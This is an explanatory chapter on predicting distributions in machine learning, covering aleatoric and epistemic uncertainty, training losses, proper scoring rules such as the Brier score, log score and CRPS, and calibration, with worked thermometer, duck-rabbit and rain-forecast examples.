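# Predicting distributions instead of single values, and checking that the probabilities are right

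## Point estimates, predicted distributions and the sources of uncertainty

A predictive model uses an input, x, to predict an output, y. The input might be a photograph, a patient's record or the state of the atmosphere this morning, and the output might be which object the photograph shows, whether the patient will recover or how warm tomorrow will be. Many models return a single value of y for each x, called a *point estimate*. Others return a *predictive distribution*, which assigns a probability to every possible y. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), treats the two as alternative approaches to the same task.

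A point estimate is simpler and often enough, but not for people who have to weigh the consequences of different outcomes. Henning (2026), in *An Introduction to Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a 20% chance of rain, which a couple planning their wedding will weigh differently from someone going for a walk. A forecast of "dry" is enough only for the walker. A point estimate also doesn't show which cases a human should check.

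### Distributions with one peak and with two

A probabilistic model estimates the *conditional distribution* p(y|x), read "the probability of y given x". This distribution describes how the outcomes would vary if the same input occurred many times.

A cheap thermometer in a water bath that a better instrument holds at exactly 20 °C might show 19.6, then 20.3, then 20.1. Here x is the temperature of the bath and y is the reading. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026) write any sensor reading as a function of the true state plus a random error, which they call observation noise.

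A reading can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, so p(y|x) is a *density*, measured in probability per degree. The area under the density between two values is the probability that a reading lands between them. Suppose the density is a bell curve (a normal, or Gaussian, distribution) with a *mean*, or average reading, of 20 °C. Its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.25, and the square root of that, the *standard deviation*, is 0.5 °C. About two-thirds of the readings then fall between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, and about 95% between 19 and 21 °C. The density at the peak is about 0.8 per degree. For a thermometer with a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, it would be about 4 per degree, which is possible because a density, unlike a probability, can exceed 1.

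The second example is a drawing. In October 1892 the German humour magazine *Fliegende Blätter* printed an unsigned picture of a head that people can see as a duck's or as a rabbit's. Let x be the drawing and y the animal that the next viewer names. If viewers divide evenly, p(y|x) is a list with two entries, duck 0.5 and rabbit 0.5. (How real viewers divide is a matter for experiment.)

The drawing differs from the thermometer most clearly when the output is a number. Suppose each viewer marks the animal's mouth on a print 10 cm wide. In the familiar version the duck's bill points left and the rabbit faces right, so the marks cluster near 1 cm and near 9 cm. Their mean is 5 cm and their standard deviation is about 4 cm. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation is highest at 5 cm, where neither animal has a mouth and nobody puts a mark. Adjusting the width of the curve is enough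 for the thermometer, but it does not help here because the distribution needs two separate peaks.

Henning gives the example of a car in the middle lane approaching a point where the road splits. Half of the human drivers in the data steer left and half steer right, so the average steering angle leads straight into the divider. *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) makes the same point about physical science in general. Point prediction by least squares assumes a distribution with one peak, and that assumption fails where the physics allows several answers.

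### How a network outputs a distribution

A neural network computes features of the input layer by layer, and its last part, the *output head*, turns those features into an answer. To predict a distribution, the head outputs its parameters, the few numbers that fully determine the distribution.

For classes, the usual head is the *softmax*. The network produces one raw score per class, and the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which makes the results positive and makes them add up to 1. Scores of 2.0 for duck, 1.9 for rabbit and −1.0 for anything else become probabilities of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.03. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) notes that such a head can in principle represent any distribution over a finite list of classes, but that numerical outputs don't allow this generality. For those, the designer first has to pick a family of curves.

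The most common choice is a single bell curve, and a *mean-variance network* outputs its mean and variance. The head has to transform the raw output for the variance, which could otherwise be negative. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, has the network output the logarithm of the standard deviation, then takes the exponential to get a positive number. Raw outputs of 20.0 and −0.69 give the thermometer's curve, with mean 20 and standard deviation 0.5. For the marks on the drawing, a *mixture density network* can output the centres and widths of two bell curves and a weight for each, using a softmax to make the weights add up to 1.

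The head makes it possible for the network to predict the right distribution, but whether the network comes close depends on the data and on the training loss, the penalty that training minimises.

### Three causes of spread

A predictive distribution can be broad because of observation noise. The bath has one temperature, and the readings scatter around it.

A distribution can also be broad because the input is ambiguous. "Duck" and "rabbit" are both correct answers for the duck-rabbit drawing, so even a perfect record of every viewer's answer would contain both.

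The remaining source of uncertainty is what the training data leave undetermined. Suppose the data contain only baths between 15 and 25 °C, and the model must predict the reading at 80 °C. The data don't show whether the thermometer runs, say, two degrees high when it is hot. A sensible predicted distribution is therefore wide, even though repeated readings at 80 °C may scatter as little as those at 20 °C.

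Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate ignorance from the rest with a standard identity, the law of total variance. Write θ for the parameters of the model and D for the training data. Then

Var(y | x, D) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]),

where the outer average E and the outer variance run over all the values of θ that remain plausible after training. Say two values are equally plausible. With one of them the model predicts readings around 80 °C, with the other around 82 °C, and in both cases with a variance of 0.25. The average of the variances is 0.25. The two means each lie one degree from their midpoint, so the variance of the means is 1. The total is 1.25, and most of it comes from not knowing which θ is right. Enough readings at 80 °C would remove that part and leave the 0.25.

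The identity does not separate noise from ambiguity. The average variance for the marks on the drawing would be about 16 square centimetres even for a model with nothing left to learn, and that figure does not show that the marks form two tight clusters.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers call the average of the variances *aleatoric* uncertainty, after the Latin for dice, and the variance of the means *epistemic* uncertainty, after the Greek for knowledge. For a given set of input variables, more training data does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but it could reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili would give even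 odds in both cases, but could answer the question about the word with a dictionary.

How much uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the inputs used. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the model uses one feature of each case but separate when it uses two. With one feature, the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric, and adding the second removes it. But a model with more inputs has more to learn, so epistemic uncertainty tends to rise. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If falling battery voltage causes some of the thermometer's scatter, adding that voltage to x narrows p(y|x). A caption under the drawing would probably shift most viewers' answers in the same way.

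*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated worlds in which a hidden state fully determines the outcome, such as whether a journal accepts a paper. The model reads a memo that reveals only part of this state. Several states produce the same memo but different outcomes, so all the aleatoric uncertainty comes from what the memo leaves out. The investigators can increase that uncertainty by leaving out more.

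Haußmann and colleagues say that better inputs would not remove the randomness in radioactive decay and other quantum events, but they grant that a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details. For most practical purposes, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is what *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". Sale and colleagues give the example of a pendulum released by hand. Its starting angle on one occasion is a fixed quantity that a better sensor could pin down, so the uncertainty is epistemic. If the angle is instead treated as varying from release to release, the uncertainty is aleatoric.

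Researchers use the terms aleatoric and epistemic inconsistently. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025) labels the extra spread from missing features epistemic, where Henning and *JUCAL* would call it aleatoric. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. In one of their examples, training has left a model with two candidate predictions, that an event is certain and that it is impossible. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how far the candidates disagree say it is at its maximum here, while those who count the remaining candidates say it is close to its minimum. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments with a wide range of methods in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between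 0.8 and 0.999. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute the confusion to researchers using only two words to discuss a model's present uncertainty, the part of it that new data would remove, the model's accuracy and the scatter in the data.

The objection in Young (2026), *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, seems the most serious, because it does not depend on anyone's loose wording. Young imagines inputs of two types, 0 and 1. All training data have x = 0, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. At x = 1 the outcome equals a fixed hidden bit. A model predicting at x = 1 faces one full bit of uncertainty, all of it due to ignorance, since anyone who knew the bit would have none. A single example at x = 1 would remove this uncertainty, but no number of examples at x = 0 would reduce it. Being due to ignorance is therefore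 different from being reducible by more training data. Young divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind removes and a part that only data from elsewhere removes. A milder form of the problem arises when a small share η of the training inputs have x = 1. More data then does reduce the uncertainty, but the number of samples needed grows like 1/η.

The remedy is fairly easy, which is to state which inputs the model receives and which further data anyone could collect. The dispute also matters less for checking probabilities than the amount of debate suggests, because a single predictive distribution merges the two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias could be anything. The predicted probability of heads is 1/2 for both. The difference appears only when the same coin is tossed repeatedly. After ten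 heads in a row, the probability of heads should stay at 1/2 for the fair coin and rise to 11/12 for the unknown one, if every bias was equally plausible at the start.

### One outcome per input

An experimenter can hold the bath at 20 °C, take a thousand readings and compare them with the prediction. Few problems allow this kind of repetition. Each patient, loan or day's weather has only one outcome. If a model assigns a patient a 30% risk and the patient falls ill, that outcome doesn't show whether the 30% was exactly right or badly wrong.

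Collecting data on more patients does not solve this by itself. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients fall ill, and no two have the same record. Each may have had a 30% risk, or 300 may have been certain to fall ill and the other 700 certain to stay well. As *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) observes, we cannot tell from the outcomes alone even whether the true probabilities are all 0 or 1. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves a similar result. It compares the true distribution with randomly chosen alternatives that have the same inputs. As long as no input repeats, the outcomes look statistically the same under both, so a test that reliably accepts data from the true distribution will also accept data from some alternative.

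Some researchers doubt that there is a true probability to recover. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) uses credit default as an example. If two of three borrowers with a certain combination of attributes defaulted, few people would call 2/3 the true probability for that combination, since one more borrower would change it. Predictions also depend on which past data are used. For about 10% of the cases from 2018, predictions differed by at least 10% between models fitted to one year of data and models fitted to four. This concern is reasonable for social data but weaker for a thermometer, where repeated measurements give p(y|x) a clear meaning.

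Investigators have several ways around this difficulty, but each has limitations. In theory, they can assume a true distribution and work out which scores reward a model, on average, for predicting it. Dai and colleagues note that on real data such a score mixes the model's error with uncertainty that no model could remove, so the score alone does not show how close the probabilities are to the truth. In a simulation, investigators know the true distribution. For example, one memo in *ProbabilityBench* describes a sound theoretical paper of narrow interest whose probability of acceptance is exactly 0.860, and a model's answer can be compared with that number. However, success in a simulated world may not carry over to the real one. Investigators can also give many people the same input and count their answers. If they show fifty people an image, the share who say it shows a duck still has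 a standard error of about seven percentage points, and it can depend on how the question is asked. Where each input has only one outcome, investigators pool cases with similar predictions, such as those near 30%, and count how often the event occurred, but errors in opposite directions can cancel within a pool. Systems in daily use, such as weather forecasts, supply many outcomes for this kind of check, but under conditions that nobody controls.

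## What each training loss makes a model predict

Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimize the average loss over the training examples, so the choice of loss determines what the network's output means. With the same data, one loss gives a mean, another a median, and a third a whole distribution.

### Squared error and the mean

The usual loss for a numerical output is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², where f(x) is the model's output and y is the observed value. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) derives the function f that minimizes the average squared error when the data are unlimited and the network is flexible enough to represent any function.

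Write m(x) for the conditional mean, the average of y over all cases with input x. Adding and subtracting m(x) inside the bracket gives

(f(x) − y)² = (f(x) − m(x))² + 2(f(x) − m(x))(m(x) − y) + (m(x) − y)².

Now hold x fixed and average over y. In the middle term only m(x) − y varies, and its average is zero by the definition of the mean, so the term vanishes. The last term becomes the variance of y at that x. Averaging over the inputs as well leaves

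E[(f(x) − y)²] = E[(f(x) − m(x))²] + E[Var(y|x)].

Training can change only the first term on the right, which reaches zero when f(x) = m(x) for every input. The second term, the residual variance, remains however good the fit. A perfectly trained least-squares model therefore predicts the conditional mean for each input, and its remaining error equals the average variance over all inputs. The model doesn't show which inputs have large variances.

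Suppose that for some input the output is +1 or −1 with equal chance, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean is 0. Predicting 0 gives an expected squared error of 1.01, of which 1 comes from the distance to either peak and 0.01 from the noise. Predicting +1 gives 2.01, the average of 0.01 for outputs from the upper peak and 4.01 for outputs from the lower one. Training therefore settles on 0, even though an output within 0.5 of 0 requires noise of at least five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. More data would not help, because 0 minimizes the expected squared error.

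### Medians, quantiles and mismatched losses

Training with the absolute error, |f(x) − y|, makes a model predict the median. If the model raises its prediction by a small step, the loss falls by that step for every outcome above the prediction and rises by the same amount for every outcome below it. The two effects balance when half of the outcomes lie on each side.

The median is hardly more useful in the two-peak example. Within the gap between the peaks, moving the prediction closer to one peak moves it equally far from the other, so the expected absolute error stays at about 1, compared with 1.04 for predicting +1. Where training stops within the gap therefore depends largely on chance.

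Weighting the absolute error differently above and below the prediction makes a model predict a quantile other than the median. The *pinball loss* at level τ multiplies the absolute error by τ when the outcome is above the prediction and by 1 − τ when it is below. Raising the prediction slightly therefore reduces the expected loss at a rate of τ times the probability of an outcome above it, and increases the loss at a rate of (1 − τ) times the probability of an outcome below it. These rates are equal when a share τ of the outcomes lies below the prediction. With τ = 0.9, predicting too low gives nine times the loss of predicting too high by the same amount, and the best prediction for a thermometer with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C is 20.64 °C. Several networks trained at different levels, or one network with an output for each level, can approximate the whole distribution.

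A loss can score a worse forecast above a better one when it does not match the quantity that the forecaster predicted. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters of a very volatile simulated asset price over 100,000 days. A "statistician" knew how the simulation worked and always predicted the true conditional mean. An "optimist" always predicted 5, and a "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against the optimist's 22.73 and the pessimist's 7.61. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error, which is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

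The reason is that the price distribution is strongly skewed, with a median of only 0.455 times its mean. A forecaster who knew that forecasts would be judged by absolute error, and so predicted the median, scored 0.86 and beat all three. The absolute percentage error, which divides the absolute error by the outcome, was worse still, because the best strategy in the simulation was to predict a number as close to zero as possible, whatever the state of the market. In the surveys of businesses that Gneiting collected, between 9% and 52% of respondents used the absolute percentage error. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the loss in advance or naming the quantity wanted, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and then using a loss that fits it.

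### Least squares as a fitted bell curve

Squared error also has an interpretation in terms of probability. Suppose a model predicts a bell curve with centre f(x) and the same standard deviation σ for every input. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the observed output, is then

NLL = ln σ + ½ ln(2π) + (y − f(x))² / (2σ²).

If σ is fixed, the first two terms are constants and the last is the squared error times a constant, so the same f minimises both the NLL and the squared error. Bishop then minimises over σ too, and finds that the best σ² is the average squared error after training. Anyone who trains by least squares and reports "plus or minus" the typical error is therefore using a predictive distribution, a bell curve with the same width for every input.

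Least squares also works for data that isn't bell-shaped, because the derivation of the conditional mean made no assumption about the shape of p(y|x). Assuming a bell curve matters when someone uses the result as a distribution, because least squares gives the same result for any distribution with the same mean and variance.

In the two-peak example, the best single bell curve has mean 0 and variance 1.01, and its expected NLL is ½ ln(2πe × 1.01), or about 1.42 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the true density, the expected NLL is ln 2 for the uncertainty about which peak the output will come from, plus ½ ln(2πe × 0.01) for the noise around that peak. The sum is 0.69 − 0.88, or about −0.19, which is negative because the density near the peaks exceeds 1. The gap of 1.61 nats means that the true density assigns typical outcomes about five times the density that the bell curve does.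 A mixture density network can close this gap because it can put a separate curve on each peak.

A single bell curve can at least have a different width for each input, but only if the loss scores the centre and the width together. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, list the variance among the quantities that no loss on a single number can target. The argument uses a theorem by Osband that Gneiting reports. Suppose there were such a loss. If the outcome is always 0, or always 1, its variance is 0, so predicting 0 would be best. If the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the expected loss is the average of those two cases, so predicting 0 would again be best, even though the variance is now 0.25. The NLL of a bell curve avoids this problem because it scores the mean and the variance as a pair, though learning the variance can cause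 other difficulties in training.

### Scores that reward the true probabilities

For classes, the mean gives the whole distribution, whereas the mean of the marks on the animal's mouth was a place that nobody marked. If each observation is coded as a list with a 1 for the class that occurred and a 0 for every other class, the average of each entry is the probability of that class. For example, if half of the viewers of the duck-rabbit drawing answer "duck", coded (1, 0), and half answer "rabbit", coded (0, 1), the mean is (0.5, 0.5). Bishop shows that least squares on targets coded this way recovers the class probabilities.

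The standard loss for classifiers is *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the class that occurred. It is the NLL for classes, and statisticians also call it the *log score*. It also recovers the probabilities, because of a property it shares with squared error.

Let S(P, y) be the penalty when a forecaster predicts the distribution P and the outcome is y. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when the outcomes really come from Q. The score is *proper* if

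S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that no other prediction beats the true distribution on average. It is *strictly proper* if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Some authors treat scores as rewards, which reverses the inequality.

Take an event with true probability q, and let the model predict p. The Brier score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

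q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected log score is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

and its derivative with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). This is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = q and nowhere else. With more than two classes, the expected log score exceeds its minimum by Σ qₖ ln(qₖ/pₖ), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero only if every predicted probability is right.

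Properness is easy to lose. The absolute error |p − y| looks like a natural way to score a probability, but its expected value is q + p(1 − 2q). If q is below one half, this is smallest at p = 0. The expected penalties for an event with a true probability of 0.3 show the difference:

| Predicted probability | Brier score | Log score (nats) | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |
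| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A forecaster paid by absolute error would call the event impossible. A model trained on it would learn to do the same.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows the same effect in real forecasts. It used 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each with five runs of a weather model. The forecast was a bell curve centred on the average of the runs, with a standard deviation equal to that of the runs times a factor r. The runs agreed too closely, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars when the typical error of their average was 3.30. The ratio of error to spread was 1.55, so a sensible r is well above 1. Under four proper scores, the best r was between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper scores that sound reasonable, the predicted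 density at the observed pressure and the predicted probability of landing within one millibar of it, the best r was 0.05 and 0.02, which amounts to forecasting with near-certainty.

Researchers disagree about how to classify squared error. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) classifies root mean squared error as nonproper and blames its continued use for confusion and badly tuned forecast systems. Waghmare and Ziegel classify the squared error of the predicted mean as proper, but not strictly so. Whether squared error is proper depends on how one applies it to a distribution. If the score uses only the predicted mean, the true two-peaked density and a bell curve of any width centred on 0 all score 1.01, so the score can't distinguish the true density from bad forecasts. If the score averages the squared error over random draws from the forecast, the true density scores 2.02, worse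 than the 1.01 for a point forecast of 0, so this version is improper. Neither version can train a model to predict two peaks.

Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, also for a model with inputs, the average of a strictly proper score over inputs and outcomes is smallest only when the model predicts the true conditional distribution at essentially every input. No input has to occur twice, so a network can learn probabilities from data with one outcome per patient or per day. But the theorem concerns the expected score, which can differ from the score on a finite training set. A network that memorised its training examples and gave probability 1 to each recorded class would have a perfect log score on them, so models should be judged by their scores on new cases.

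All proper scores rank the true distribution first, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, even with infinite data. Real models are always imperfect, so the choice of score matters in practice.

### The CRPS and outcomes thought very unlikely

The main alternative to the log score for numerical outcomes is the *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS. Let F(t) be the predicted probability that the outcome is at most t. Then

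CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt,

where 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the outcome y is at most t and 0 otherwise. For each threshold t, the expression inside the integral is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most t", and the integral adds these scores over all thresholds. If the true probabilities are G(t), the result for the Brier score applies at each threshold, and the expected CRPS is

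∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt + ∫ G(t)(1 − G(t)) dt.

The first integral is zero only when F and G agree, so the CRPS is strictly proper (for distributions with a finite mean).

An equivalent formula is CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. This makes the score easy to estimate for a model that can produce samples but not densities. Gneiting and Raftery note that the score has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a point forecast. We can therefore use it to compare a point forecast directly with a distribution. In the two-peak example, a point forecast of 0 has an expected CRPS of 1.00, the bell curve with variance 1.01 has 0.60, and the true density has 0.53.

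The log score and the CRPS differ most when the outcome was very unlikely under the forecast. For the thermometer's bell curve, with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 0.5 °C, a reading of 22.5 °C has a log score of 12.7 and a CRPS of 2.2 °C. At 25 °C, the log score is 50.2 and the CRPS is 4.7 °C. Doubling the distance from the mean roughly quadruples the log score, because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance, but only about doubles the CRPS. For classes, the Brier score also rises less than the log score as the outcome becomes less likely under the forecast. If an event occurs after a forecast of 1%, the log score is 4.6 nats and the Brier score is 0.980. After a forecast of 0.01%, they are 9.2 nats and 0.9998. If an event occurs after a forecast of exactly zero, the log score is infinite, and so is the average over all forecasts, however good the others are.

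This severity partly explains why the best r in the pressure experiment was 2.41 under the log score but 1.62 under the CRPS. On some days the five runs gave nearly the same pressure, so the bell curve was extremely narrow and the observed pressure fell far outside it. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the larger r to those days, since widening every forecast was the only way to reduce the penalty on them. They suggest the CRPS as a less sensitive alternative.

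The log score heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to something that then happens. This is a problem if the surprising values are typing errors or readings from broken sensors, because a few bad records can dominate training. The heavy penalty is appropriate if they are real events, such as floods.

Researchers also disagree in principle about whether a forecast that narrowly misses should score better than one that misses by a lot. Gneiting and Raftery quote Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability a scientist gives to a small interval around the true value should count. Among smooth scores, only the log score, up to rescaling and terms that depend on the outcome alone, is both proper and *local* in this sense. Atmospheric scientists have argued instead that a forecast deserves credit for probability placed near the outcome. If the temperature turns out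 to be 20 °C, a forecast concentrated around 21 °C is more useful than one concentrated around 30 °C.

The two-peaked density shows a drawback of scoring by distance. If the forecast is the true density and the outcome is +1, the CRPS is 0.51. If the outcome is 0, which the forecast made almost impossible, the CRPS is 0.47, a slightly better score, because 0 is closer than +1 to the forecast's values on average. The log score worsens from −0.7 to 48.6 nats. The CRPS is still proper, since properness concerns averages over many outcomes, but a low CRPS on one case is weak evidence that the forecast gave much probability to what happened. It seems wise to report both scores when the outcomes may form separate clusters.

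### When a point estimate is enough

A person who has a predictive distribution can choose the action with the smallest expected loss. A point estimate is enough if it leads to the same choice. For example, if the loss is the squared error, the mean is the best action whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. For a known pinball loss, the best action is a quantile. If running out of a product costs a shop nine times as much per unit as overstocking, the shop needs only the 90% quantile of demand.

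A point estimate is also enough if the spread does not affect the choice. A council deciding whether to salt the roads can use a forecast of 12 °C without knowing whether the standard deviation is one degree or two, but it would need to know if the forecast were 2 °C, because the spread would then affect the chance of freezing.

With two separate peaks, acting on the mean can fail completely, as it does for the car where the road splits.

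Yes-or-no decisions require probabilities even when the outcome isn't a number. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 10 if some event occurs. If the event has probability p, skipping the precaution costs 10p on average, so taking it is cheaper on average whenever p exceeds 0.1. Over 100 days with p = 0.2, taking the precaution every day costs 100, while never taking it costs 200 on average. A model that returns only the more likely answer would predict "no event" on all 100 days, and acting on its predictions would be the wrong choice whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

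Its builder could lower the threshold so that the model outputs "yes" above 0.1, but that would suit only people whose precaution costs a tenth of their potential loss. Someone whose precaution costs 6 against the same loss of 10 should act only above 0.6. Publishing the probability lets each of them apply their own threshold.

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) uses the same one-to-ten ratio to explain why the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts issues probabilities. It measures the value of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over Europe, on a scale where 0 is the value of knowing only how often such rain falls and 1 is the value of a perfect forecast. A single high-resolution forecast had no value for people whose cost of protection was a very small or very large share of the loss. Probabilities from an ensemble, a set of runs of the weather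 model, were worth more at every ratio of cost to loss and were useful to a much wider range of people. Not all of this gain comes from stating probabilities, because the comparison is between two forecasting systems as well as two kinds of output. Adding a spread based on past errors improved the single forecast, but it still did not match the ensemble several days ahead.

The same decision gives the Brier score a practical meaning. Suppose the loss is 1, the cost of acting is c, and each person acts when the forecast p exceeds their c. Suppose also that people's costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event does not occur, everyone with c below p has paid c unnecessarily, so the average waste is the integral of c from 0 to p, which is p²/2. If the event does occur, everyone with c above p has lost 1, but with a perfect forecast they would have paid only c. Each of them has wasted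 1 − c, so the average waste is (1 − p)²/2. Both averages are half the forecast's Brier score.

Other proper scores correspond to other mixtures of people. Gneiting and Raftery give the weight that the log score places on a cost-loss ratio c as 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is 4 at c = 0.5 and about 1,000 at c = 0.001. The log score therefore suits forecasts for people who can take a very cheap precaution against a very large loss. For them, the difference between a probability of 0.01% and one of 1% can decide whether to act.

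All of this assumes that people want the lowest average cost. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 on average, again with a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss. In his example, the average monthly loss was smallest when the warning system gave false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard, but the losses in the worst months were smallest when it did so on 23% of those days. People can therefore use the same forecasts, but someone whom a single bad month could ruin should act at a lower probability than someone who cares only about the average.

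## What calibration means and what it leaves out

Because a proper score also counts uncertainty that no model could remove, its value can be hard to interpret. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15. Its probabilities may be exactly right if the outcomes are that unpredictable, or poor if a better model could predict nearly every outcome. Calibration is a narrower property, which is whether the probabilities match how often the outcomes happen.

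### Calibration for a yes-or-no event

A model is *calibrated* for an event if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, the event occurs in a share p. This has to hold for every p that the model uses. Write f(x) for the probability that the model gives to input x, and let y be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then the condition is

P(y = 1 | f(x) = p) = p.

The definition of calibration conditions on the model's output, not the input, so it concerns the whole set of cases that receive the same probability, however different they are in other ways.

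By 1920, weather forecasters were already comparing predicted probabilities of rain with how often it rained. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table that Hallenbeck published that year, covering 123 forecasts. It rained after 7 of the 31 forecasts between 20% and 29%, or 23% of the time. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53% of the time. That is above the forecast range, but with only 15 forecasts, a gap of that size could easily be chance.

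Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the same comparison for 85 forecasts. Rain fell in only about half of the cases with a forecast of 80% or more, and Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. But he also warned that a good match between forecasts and frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because the most useful ones are those near 0 or 1. In another of his examples it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who gave 0.3 every time would have matched the frequency exactly and scored 0.42, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice those of the score used here.)

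### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into terms that separate how well the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies from how useful the forecasts are in Brier's sense. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives the formulas, which follow from algebra already used for the Brier score.

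Sort N forecasts by their value. Suppose that the value Pₖ occurs nₖ times and that the event happens in a share fₖ of those cases. Let f̄ be the share of all N cases in which the event happens. Within one group, the average Brier score is (Pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ), by the same calculation that gave the expected score of a forecast p for an event with probability q. Averaging over the groups gives

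B = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² + Σ (nₖ/N) fₖ(1 − fₖ).

The average of the fₖ is f̄, and the average of their squares is f̄² plus their variance. The second sum is therefore f̄(1 − f̄) minus the variance of the fₖ, so

B = Σ (nₖ/N)(Pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f̄)² + f̄(1 − f̄).

The terms are called *reliability*, *resolution* and *uncertainty*, in that order. Reliability is zero for calibrated forecasts and grows as calibration gets worse, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event is likely from cases where it is unlikely, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

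Take a town where it rains on half of all days. Rain falls on 80% of the days that follow a wet day and on 20% of the days that follow a dry one. Five forecasters, four of whom use yesterday's weather, get these scores:

| Forecast after a wet day / after a dry day | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
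| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

The constant forecast of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but has the second-worst score. The forecasters who exaggerate (0.9 and 0.1) or are too timid (0.6 and 0.4) both beat it, because a small error in the probabilities worsens the score less than ignoring yesterday's weather does. The forecaster in the last row reverses the two probabilities and has the worst score, yet has the same resolution as the other three who use yesterday's weather. Anyone who noticed the reversal could swap the two numbers and have the best forecasts in the table.

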